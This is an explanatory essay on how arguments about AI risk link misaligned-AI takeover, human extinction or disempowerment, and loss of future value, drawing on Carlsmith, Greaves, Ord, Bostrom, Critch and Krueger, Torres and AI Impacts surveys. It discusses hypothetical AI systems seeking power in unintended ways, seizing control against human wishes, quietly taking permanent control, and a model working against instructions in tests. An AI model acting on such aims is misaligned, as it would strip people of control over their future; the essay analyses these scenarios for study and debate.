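# Misaligned AI, human extinction and bad futures: how arguments about AI risk join three different claims

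## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Many researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence think it could end in catastrophe for humanity. In the most familiar version of their argument, AI systems are far more capable than people and have aims that nobody intended. These systems take power, humans die out or lose all influence over events, and a future that could have been very good has little or no value. People on both sides of the debate often use a single word, such as "doom", for all of this.

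Spelled out, the argument is a chain of three claims.

1. The takeover claim: advanced AI turns out misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with what its developers or users intend, and it takes over, meaning that it seizes effectively all power from humans against their wishes.
2. The displacement claim: humans then stop being the ones who shape the future. Either they go extinct, so that no living member of the species *Homo sapiens* remains, or they survive but permanently lose meaningful influence, which writers on AI risk call disempowerment.
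3. The value claim: the future therefore loses most of the value it could have had.

Critics argue that each of these claims could be false even if the earlier ones are true, so each needs its own support. They say the words "doom", "extinction" and "existential risk" obscure this because speakers sometimes use them for all the claims together and sometimes for only one.

The standard example makes the argument's three claims look like one. In the version Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave on the podcast AXRP (2021), an AI system wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. If the system wins, all three claims come true together: it has taken power against human wishes, people are at best an obstacle to it, and a universe of paperclips is no good to anybody. But suppose the system wants a large civilisation of its own kind, with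 friendship and curiosity in it, and no human asked for this. The system is just as misaligned, and its seizure of power is just as much a takeover, though whether the future has lost most of its value is now debatable.

A system that has taken over holds effectively all power, so it has already disempowered people for the time being. The displacement claim mostly adds that this loss of power is permanent, which takeover doesn't guarantee, because people might win control back or the system might return some of it. Extinction is a much larger step from takeover than displacement is, since a system can hold all power and leave people alive.

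Anyone who puts a number on the danger has to multiply along the chain:

P(value lost by this route) = P(takeover) × P(displacement, given takeover) × P(most value lost, given both)

In an invented example, two people both put the chance of takeover at 20 percent and the chance of displacement after takeover at 90 percent. One thinks it 95 percent likely that most value is then lost, and the other thinks it 40 percent likely. The first therefore puts the overall chance of losing most value this way at about 17 percent, and the second at about 7 percent. Their answers differ by more than a factor of two, although they agree on every forecast about who ends up in control. The first person's probability of "doom" is nearly the same whether the word means takeover (20 percent), displacement (18 percent) or loss of value (17 percent), but the second person's falls to 7 percent if it means loss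 of value. Neither has yet estimated how likely it is that people die.

### Two senses of "alignment"

The word "misaligned" sits at the start of the chain, and people use it in two ways.

On AXRP, Christiano defined alignment in a narrow sense, which he calls intent alignment: an AI is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", and misaligned if it is not. The "you" is the system's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, though usage is vague about whether that is the developer or the user. An aligned AI can still fail to do what its principal wants. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because they think the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to do what the boss wanted. An aligned AI could make much worse mistakes, such as building a misaligned successor while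 trying to build an aligned one.

In the narrow sense, an AI can be aligned even if its principal wants something bad. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this property "aimability": the system does what its owner intends, whether that is good or bad. The post uses "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes, and argues that almost all technical work on alignment is work on aimability. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay, traces the word "alignment" to the hard technical problem of making a system whose preferences or goals match yours so closely that you can safely delegate to it. That leaves room for intermediate meanings. A developer might want an AI to follow its supervisor's instructions, share that supervisor's values, or share the collective values of humanity, and would call each of these alignment.

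In the broad sense, an AI is aligned if running it brings about good outcomes in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used "alignment" for the whole research problem of getting to such outcomes. In this usage, the alignment problem can include working out which goals are worth having, as well as how to give a machine those goals.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, defended the broad sense in a comment on Matthew Barnett's post *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023). He argued that the word was used broadly in its early years, and that including good outcomes in "alignment" makes it easier for AI companies and people in the effective altruism movement to remember that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want. In an argument with Christiano years earlier, Dai had worried that a narrow definition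 classifies some problems he thought urgent as "competence", which makes them sound less important than they are. These included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems.

Christiano objected that the broad definition covers almost everyone's work. Researchers who make AI systems more capable can say that they help those systems produce good outcomes, and so can researchers who study how to share the benefits. He also thought that the problem of a machine's motives needs its own term, whatever the rest is called. Barnett replied to Dai that the major AI companies already use "aligned" to mean something close to doing what users want within ordinary moral limits, and that the word itself suggests an AI trying to do what you want. Dai conceded that he seemed to have lost the argument. He had started saying "AI safety" or "AI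 x-safety" (the x is for "existential") when he meant the larger project.

Whether the value claim needs an argument depends on the sense of "misaligned". In the broad sense, a misaligned AI is one that fails to bring about good outcomes, so a future it controls is bad or disappointing more or less by definition. In the narrow sense, a misaligned AI is one with aims its principals did not intend. Those aims could be terrible, harmless or admirable, so the value claim needs an argument and could be false.

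This makes it easy to switch senses partway through the argument. Suppose a company finds in a test that its model works against instructions. That is evidence of misalignment in the narrow sense. Someone who then concludes that a future run by such a model would be worthless, because misaligned AI is obviously bad, has switched to the broad sense. A proponent can avoid this by keeping the narrow sense and arguing directly that futures shaped by unintended aims would have little value, or by keeping the broad sense and arguing, as part of the takeover claim, that systems with unintended aims will nearly always produce bad outcomes. The proponent has to make much the same argument under either definition.

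Critics can also confuse different senses of "aligned". If someone describes a splendid civilisation of misaligned AI systems, others may reply that the systems must have been aligned after all, since the civilisation is so splendid. That is correct in the broad sense of "aligned", but it doesn't show how likely systems that escaped their makers' intentions are to produce such a civilisation.

The broad sense also does not guarantee anything for humans in particular. *Safe AI and moral AI*, another forum essay, distinguishes an AI whose decisions follow well-chosen ethical norms from one whose decisions do not unduly harm or endanger humans. According to the essay, the two can conflict, and avoiding large-scale harm should then come first. On some moral views, an AI that aimed at the best overall outcome might see no reason to keep humans in charge of it.

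### What would make a future good

The value claim needs a standard of value, and the people who argue about it do not share one. Four terms come up constantly.

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for their own sake. A child is a moral patient and a thermostat is not, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be one. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. A person-affecting view is the view that what matters is how an outcome affects people who exist now or will exist anyway, so creating extra happy beings does not make up for harm to those people. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, largely because far more beings could live in the future than are alive today.

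People who hold these views can judge the same events very differently. Imagine that an AI system kills everyone alive and then founds a civilisation of happy digital minds, far more numerous than humanity ever was. A total utilitarian who accepts that the digital minds are moral patients adds up their wellbeing and may well call this future good, while still wishing that it had come about without the killing. Someone with a person-affecting view sees several billion deaths and nothing that makes up for them. Longtermism alone does not settle the disagreement, because it is a view about the importance of the far future and leaves open what would make that future go well.

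The value claim is about losing most of the value the future could have had, which is close to one common definition of an existential catastrophe. A future can lose most of that value and still be pleasant for the people in it. For example, a few million people might live contentedly on one planet while an AI system fills the rest of the reachable universe with machinery that feels nothing. On a total view, nearly all the value that could have existed would be missing.

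### Eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions separate the claims: whether the AI is aligned in the narrow sense, whether biological humans survive, and whether the future is good, meaning that it holds a large share of the value it could have had. The answers combine in eight ways, and one can describe a case for each. The table assumes that the AI is powerful enough for its aims, or its principals' aims, to determine what happens, because a misaligned system that is weak or well contained may change very little.

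| Is the AI aligned? | Do biological humans survive? | Is the future good? | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | People use obedient AI to end disease and poverty, and they govern it wisely |
| Yes | Yes | No | Aligned AI serves a cruel regime that nobody can ever remove |
| Yes | No | Yes | People choose to become emulations (working copies of human minds run on computers), and their digital descendants thrive |
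| Yes | No | No | Rival states order their aligned AI systems to fight a war that kills everyone, and nothing of worth comes after |
| No | Yes | Yes | AI takes power against human wishes, then treats people and other minds well |
| No | Yes | No | AI leaves humans alive but powerless and spends everything else on a pointless project |
| No | No | Yes | AI replaces humanity and builds a rich civilisation of flourishing minds |
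| No | No | No | AI kills everyone and makes paperclips |

The standard argument is about the paperclip case and the case in which humans survive but have no power. People usually contrast these with the hope that humans will use obedient AI wisely. The other combinations get less attention.

Two of them pair an aligned AI with a bad future, and several writers consider that a real danger. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, an essay first written for a course in May 2025, argues that nobody yet knows which goals a powerful AI ought to have. The essay says that not knowing what to aim at matters little with a foam sword but does matter with a nuclear weapon, and it concludes that people must not give powerful AI any goals for now. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai lists "non-takeover AI risks", which can do damage even if no AI ever seizes power. One is the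 welfare of the AI systems themselves. If they can suffer, a society with perfectly obedient AI might contain an enormous amount of misery, and Dai points out that preventing it may depend on understanding consciousness, a hard philosophical problem. He thinks at least one of the risks on his list will likely stay unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Barnett's post also belongs here, since he expects people to use aligned AI mostly for their own consumption.

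Very different outcomes can count as human extinction. In the emulation case, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left, so humanity is extinct by the definition above. Yet nobody has died against their will, and the people who made the choice may regard the emulations as themselves. Humanity is also extinct in the war case, so a survey that asked only for the probability of human extinction would count both.

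The fact that all eight combinations are possible doesn't show how likely each one is. A proponent of the standard argument can accept that a misaligned AI might build a flourishing civilisation, but hold that the chance is tiny because so few of the aims an AI could end up with would lead to one. A critic can see the paperclip case as possible but a poor guide to the aims that real systems will have. They disagree about how likely a flourishing civilisation is, compared with paperclips, if the AI is misaligned and humans go extinct.

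## How existential catastrophe is defined, and whether it requires that humans die out

Under most definitions philosophers have given of "existential catastrophe", one can happen while every living person stays alive and comfortable, and the human species can disappear without one happening. Many people who hear that AI could cause an existential catastrophe probably take it to mean that AI could kill everyone.

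### From "intelligent life" to expected value

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The bad outcome is the existential catastrophe, and the risk is the chance that it happens. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* keeps both halves of the definition, but specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is "for desirable future development".

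The word "desirable" matters a lot when the threat is AI. A misaligned AI that has killed everyone is arguably intelligent life that began on Earth, so on a literal reading intelligent life has survived. If the AI then makes paperclips forever, development continues but none of it is desirable, so the outcome is an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition.

Bostrom deliberately left the human species out of his definition. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation. He sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what people have reason to value. If humans evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, he writes, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe".

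In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He adds in a note that "humanity" should include any "new kinds of moral agents" that humans give rise to. A moral agent is a being that can respond to moral reasons. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only known moral agents, and he says he does not mean to exclude the value of animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

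Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent, but they may apply differently to some AI successors. A civilisation of AI systems could be intelligent and enjoy itself without ever acting on a moral reason. It would be Earth-originating intelligent life in Bostrom's sense, but not obviously part of "humanity" in Ord's.

Both definitions depend on the word "potential", which is hard to define precisely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show the difficulty with two stories about a totalitarian regime that takes over the world. In the first, nobody can escape, and thousands of years later a supervolcano kills everyone. If existential catastrophe means extinction, it happened at the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition gives the better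 answer, that it happened at the takeover. In the second story, people have a slight chance of escaping, and his definition gives no clear answer. If the takeover counts as a catastrophe and people then escape, the loss was not permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. "Value" here means whatever we care about and want in the world, so the definition doesn't mention humans.

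Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, surveys possible definitions and settles on one close to this. She first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, but rejects this for two reasons. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction could be the catastrophe. And if artificial intelligence or some other kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens*, she writes, this "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided the new beings were intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). In a footnote, she adds that even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

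Her own definition is "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", where "humanity" is short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. Leaving permanence aside, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

Here E is the expected value of the future before the event, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The symbol α stands for the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 percent, but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

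Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future now has an expected value of 100 and would be worth 0 after immediate extinction. AI systems then replace all humans. Based on the evidence, there is a 30 percent chance that they build a future worth 100 and a 70 percent chance that they build one worth 0. The expected value falls to 30, a loss of 70 percent. This human extinction is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent.

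The probabilities in Greaves's definition are those that the available evidence supports. She also considers a version that uses the future's actual value. On that version, people who saw an AI take over could not be sure that they had witnessed an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on what the AI did over the following centuries. On the evidence-based version, which she prefers, they could make the judgement at the time, and it would be correct even if the future turned out well by luck.

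### Three test cases

Three of the cases described earlier show how the definitions differ. In the first, a misaligned AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation. In the second, it leaves humans comfortable but powerless for ever and fills the rest of the reachable universe with machinery that feels nothing. In the third, everyone chooses to become an emulation, and the emulations flourish. The table shows whether each case is an existential catastrophe under each definition, assuming that the evidence at the time makes it nearly certain that the future will unfold this way.

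| Definition | AI kills everyone, then flourishes | Humans comfortable but powerless for ever | Everyone chooses emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bostrom | No, if what the AI systems do is desirable | Yes | No, if what the emulations do is desirable |
| Ord | No, if the AI systems are moral agents | Yes | No, if the emulations are moral agents |
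| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | No, if the AI civilisation has enough value | Yes | No, if the emulations' future has enough value |
| Greaves | No, if the loss of expected value is below the chosen fraction | Yes | No, if the loss of expected value is below the chosen fraction |

If the successors meet these conditions, the species-based definition gives the opposite answer to the other four definitions in each case. Two people who say they want to prevent existential catastrophe could therefore disagree about all three cases.

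The answers in the second case depend on what happens far away from any human. Suppose the AI fills the universe with flourishing minds instead of machinery that feels nothing. Life on Earth is the same and people are just as powerless, but there may now be no existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, or Greaves's. Under Ord's own definition, the answer depends on whether those minds are moral agents. So permanent human disempowerment is not by itself enough to make an outcome an existential catastrophe.

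People might not know that an existential catastrophe has happened to them. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it. She thinks the existential catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, not when people learn the truth. This follows from her definition, which is based on what an event would cause. A definition based on how pessimistic people should become on hearing of the event would count the discovery as a catastrophe too. By Greaves's definition, an AI that quietly took permanent control would have caused the catastrophe at that point, even if people lived well for another century before they noticed.

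In the third case, the emulations might talk and act like the people they came from but have no experiences. Greaves would then probably have to call the change an existential catastrophe, even though everyone chose it and nobody may ever find out that the experiences are missing.

Under any of the last four definitions in the table, anyone who calls AI takeover an existential catastrophe is also making the value claim. So estimates of "existential risk from AI", unlike estimates of the chance that AI kills every human, involve a judgement about how good an AI-run future would be, whether or not the forecaster has thought about it.

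### Human extinction as a research target

The loss of "a large fraction of expected value" is a hard target for researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 directions for technical AI research and ask how each might reduce the risk of human extinction. They chose extinction over a broader class of catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and because people broadly agree that the survival of the species matters. Researchers aiming for AI that provably benefits humanity would first have to decide what counts as a benefit, and Critch and Krueger point out that people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and not in agreement.

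Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change even if they all wanted to. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" if it brings about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This differs from both the narrow and the broad senses of the word. An AI that took over against everyone's wishes but kept people alive would not count as misaligned. The term would apply to a prepotent AI that poisoned the atmosphere, even if its owners had told it to. Critch and Krueger accept that a different threshold might make sense in work less focused on survival.

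Critch and Krueger think a prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable unless people made a serious effort to prevent this. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, while machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most ways such an AI could transform the planet would remove at least one thing humans need, so an AI that transformed the planet without regard for people would probably kill them all as a side effect. How far this applies to the AI that developers might build depends on how much care they take, which Critch and Krueger don't try to estimate.

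Critch and Krueger do not say what counts as a human, or whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them continued to operate. They mention Hans Moravec, who imagined people replacing themselves with digital copies of their own minds, and Robin Hanson, who imagined an economy in which modified emulations do most of the work. Critch and Krueger leave the question open because they suspect that it makes little difference to most present-day safety research, though they say it could become important later.

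The same work partly answers this in a separate remark, which notes that humanity could go extinct willingly without ever losing the ability to prevent it, and that a careful reader may sometimes need to read "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction". On that reading, the third test case is no longer something to prevent, since everyone in it made a choice. That reading would not settle what to say about an AI that turned people into emulations without asking them.

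Preventing human extinction is a good goal for people who disagree about what a good future looks like, because they can start work without resolving the disagreement. But this goal leaves out the second test case completely. Critch and Krueger expect many methods for preventing extinction to help with other global catastrophes too, and they leave readers to judge where that is true.

### Torres's objection to the definitions

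Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who has written several books on human extinction, objects that people who use definitions like Bostrom's care too little about humans dying out. Most critics of the standard argument about AI attack it from the opposite side.

In an essay for Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently. Final extinction happens if it disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Which features successors ought to have is a question of values, so two people could agree on every fact about an AI civilisation but disagree about whether normative extinction had happened.

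The first and third test cases are terminal extinctions but not final ones, and they are not normative extinctions either if the successors have what matters. The paperclip case is a final extinction, or a normative one if one regards the AI as a successor. The second test case is not an extinction of any kind.

Torres criticizes a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL. According to the Salon essay, these ideologies are ultimately concerned only with final and normative extinction. Torres says that people with these views would see some outcomes as good in which, for example, genetic engineering produces a new species of "posthumans" within a generation or two and *Homo sapiens* then dies out, because this would show that humanity had reached the next stage of its evolution.

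Torres thinks this misleads the public. In 2023 many AI researchers and company leaders signed a short statement calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Ordinary readers are likely to think this means protecting our species, including themselves and their children. But a signatory could have meant only that *Homo sapiens* should not disappear without suitable successors. Readers can't tell from the statement alone which was meant, and people with very different views signed it.

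Bostrom's first paper on existential risk, published in 2002, can cause the same confusion. He defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, then immediately describes it as a risk in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled". Torres (2015) observes in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that the 2002 paper defines the term in more than one way.

Greaves and Ord both say their definitions are right to allow that the human species could disappear without an existential catastrophe. For Greaves, the reason to care about humans is that they are intelligent and have a high capacity for wellbeing, and a being with those features matters whatever its species. She warns against making a fetish of species boundaries. Ord's reason is that humans can work out what is right and act on it, and he would extend the word "humanity" to anything humans create that can do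 the same.

They could also say that Torres reads too much into the definitions. Greaves writes that replacement by AI *need* not be a catastrophe, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would be good. An event can also be terrible without being an existential catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style regime as an "endurable" disaster because humanity could eventually recover from it, but he added that this did not make it acceptable or minor. Similarly, someone who says the first test case is not an existential catastrophe can still think the AI has committed the worst mass murder in history.

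This answers part of the objection. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an "existential eucatastrophe", as an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. Greaves lists human enhancement and friendly advanced AI among the future events that might qualify. The definition doesn't require *Homo sapiens* to survive the event. If posthumans would lead much better lives than humans and there would be many more of them, the transition from humans to posthumans could count as a eucatastrophe even though our species ended. So Torres is right that the framework can classify the disappearance of our species as a success, at least for someone who values the successors enough.

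Part of the remaining disagreement is about what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres considers three families of views on whether extinction caused by a misaligned AI would be bad. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad, so how bad it is depends almost entirely on how it happens. People with further-loss views think that losing everything that would have come later is an additional harm. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no more humans.

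Someone with an equivalence view would find the first test case horrifying, because the AI kills everyone, but could have no objection to the third. Greaves's definition fits further-loss views better, because it uses painless extinction as its point of comparison and places most of the value at stake in the long future. She acknowledges that it is controversial whether early extinction would be enormously bad. This is less clear on a person-affecting view, for example, and people who doubt it would need a different point of comparison for existential catastrophes.

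The defenders concede a good deal about how to talk to the public. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever it fits, because "existential risk" is jargon and everyone understands extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another forum post, gives similar advice. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is a poor word for disasters in which nobody has to die, but says she keeps it for continuity with earlier work.

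Saying "extinction" only helps if speakers and listeners mean the same thing by it. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of extinction, they describe extinction as the end of "our descendants", which for some people would include emulations or even AI systems. Someone who takes "extinction" to mean the death of everyone alive has misunderstood them.

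## Where arguments and surveys join the two claims

Critics are right that some people who write about AI risk move from the displacement claim to the value claim without noticing that they have made a second claim. But the step is explicit in the most careful statement of the argument, and some of the texts that appear to make this mistake never mention the value of the future. People seem to confuse the claims most often when they label numbers, such as when a title describes a different outcome from the one in the survey question.

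### Carlsmith's sixth premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The AI systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate understanding of what power over people would do for them.

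| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
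| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises cover takeover and displacement, and the sixth is the value claim. Carlsmith gives the sixth a 95 percent probability, so it barely changes the total, which he rounds to 5 percent. But someone could accept everything else in the table and be much less sure that disempowerment would be catastrophic.

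In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. If the new total is exactly 10 percent and the value premise stays at 95 percent, the first five premises have a joint probability of about 10.5 percent. The next table shows how both totals change if only the value premise changes.

| Probability of the value premise | Total with the 2021 figures | Total with the 2022 estimate |
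|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe from 95 to 50 percent nearly halves the total, a modest change compared with the spread in Carlsmith's own estimates. He says his central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Lowering the probability to 10 percent makes a much bigger difference, however likely one thinks takeover is. A person who puts permanent disempowerment at 80 percent would go from a 76 percent chance of existential catastrophe to 8 percent.

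So Carlsmith's reasons for choosing 95 percent could matter a lot. He says he hasn't thought about this premise very much, and he discusses it only briefly. Loosely following Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilization could realistically take. Disempowerment would reduce that value much less if the AI systems that took over tended to create a good future anyway, so he considers why someone might expect them to.

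Carlsmith rejects the idea that all sufficiently intelligent systems end up with the same objectives because those objectives are intrinsically right. He argues that if programmers built an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it knew what people mean by "good". He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, since AI systems much more powerful than humans might have little to gain from being nice to them, and he adds that the atrocities intelligent humans have committed are not comforting either. He also mentions that the AI systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want or share some human aims, but he does not develop those possibilities.

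Critics of the value claim care most about the possibilities Carlsmith leaves unexplored. Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, it doesn't follow that unintended aims would nearly always lead to a future of little value. His 95 percent estimate requires all the ways an AI-run future could avoid being a catastrophe to have a combined probability of no more than 5 percent, and he doesn't estimate any of them. The figure is a candid guess, and a reader could guess 70 percent without overlooking any argument.

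Carlsmith's wording may also make the premise look more certain than it is. He expects disempowerment to be catastrophic for "the potential value of human civilization's future". If a civilisation of AI systems is not a human civilisation, this is true almost by definition, no matter how well the AI systems live. If it can count as one, as Ord's note about new kinds of moral agents would allow, the premise is a forecast that could easily be wrong. Carlsmith quotes Ord's note and tells readers to substitute their own definition if they prefer, so two readers could both give the premise a probability of 95 percent and mean different things by it.

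Carlsmith has another reason to worry about disempowerment that doesn't depend on putting the value premise at 95 percent, and someone who put it at 50 percent could still accept it. He does not think humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build, and he thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be right. But he wants people to choose that path deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, rather than have AI systems force it on them.

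People who reject the value premise may have little in common. Some expect AI successors to do well. Others hold a person-affecting view, on which a takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable might be a fairly small loss, even if the rest of the universe stayed empty forever. People in the second group can be as pessimistic about the aims of AI systems as Carlsmith is.

Even Carlsmith doesn't state the value premise separately when he shortens his argument. He worries that a long list of premises might push the final probability too low, so in an appendix he gives a version with only three. The third is that misaligned systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", which he puts at 20 percent. That number covers both the displacement claim and the value claim, so a reader who doubts only the value claim can't tell how much to change it. Carlsmith warns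 that using very few premises can hide how many things have to be true for the conclusion to hold.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) builds on his longer version and keeps the two claims separate.

### Texts that stop before the value claim

In the one-sentence 2023 statement that Torres criticised, the signatories mention only extinction, and call for the world to treat the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Torres's complaint that the statement is unclear is fair, but it does not imply that a future without humans would be worthless, and people can sign it without having a view on that. On the ordinary understanding of extinction, everyone now alive could die, which is reason enough to sign. It would be unfair to accuse the signatories of moving from one claim to the other based on this sentence.

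*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: human extinction, permanent human disempowerment and irreversible civilizational collapse. In a collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilization.

They argue that evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Extinction in particular needs its own explanation, because people live all over the world in very different conditions and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. They sketch a pathway that begins with a hazardous use or failure of AI, continues through spreading harm, failed intervention and failed recovery, and ends in an "existential outcome". They say each step from one stage to the next needs a separate argument.

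The pathway has no arrow from the existential outcome to a future of little value. Sienicki and Sienicki class all three outcomes as existential from the start. Of their three opening definitions, only the one for collapse mentions lost potential. If flourishing successors replaced humanity, that would be an existential outcome on their list simply because no humans were left. Greaves would first ask how good the successors' future was likely to be.

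This is a reasonable way to set up a study of how humans could die out or lose control, but "existential" here doesn't mean that all future value is lost. Suppose a charity takes the probability of an "existential outcome", as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, and multiplies it by the value of everything that could happen in the next billion years. The charity has then assumed that nothing of value survives in any of the three outcomes, although the probability covered only what happens to humans.

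### One survey question for extinction and disempowerment

The research group AI Impacts runs large surveys of AI researchers, which many people cite for estimates of the chance of human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, responded.

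The survey asked some respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got a version that gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", or a version limited to the next 100 years. No respondent saw more than one of these questions. The 2022 survey had included two of them.

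| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Each number covers extinction and disempowerment together. One researcher might think there is a 9 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 1 percent chance that it leaves people alive but powerless. Another might reverse the two figures. Both would answer 10 percent, and no analysis of the answers could recover the difference. So the survey doesn't show how likely AI researchers think it is that AI will kill everyone. It shows only that a consistent respondent's figure for extinction is no higher than their answer.

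The question isn't about the value of the future either. The word "similarly" suggests a loss of power about as bad for humans as extinction. A respondent who expected a wonderful AI civilisation to replace humanity would still have to include that outcome in their answer.

It would be risky to read much into the differences between the versions. The question about control describes only some of the cases that the general question covers, because if humans lose control of AI and die out, advances in AI have caused their extinction. Its probability should therefore be no higher, yet its median answer was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind. Grace and colleagues warn that wording can have large effects, and they cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential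 risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked.

Another question in the survey comes closer to the value claim. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean 9 percent.

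Grace and colleagues note that these answers are close to those about extinction and disempowerment, and suggest that those two outcomes may account for most of the probability people gave to "extremely bad". The medians fit this suggestion, but the means fit it less well. If respondents thought both outcomes were always extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" should be at least roughly as high as the mean for those outcomes. It was 9 percent, against 14 to 19 percent for the three versions of the question about them. Perhaps some respondents don't consider disempowerment extremely bad. More likely, people give smaller numbers when they divide 100 percent among several outcomes than when they consider one frightening outcome alone.

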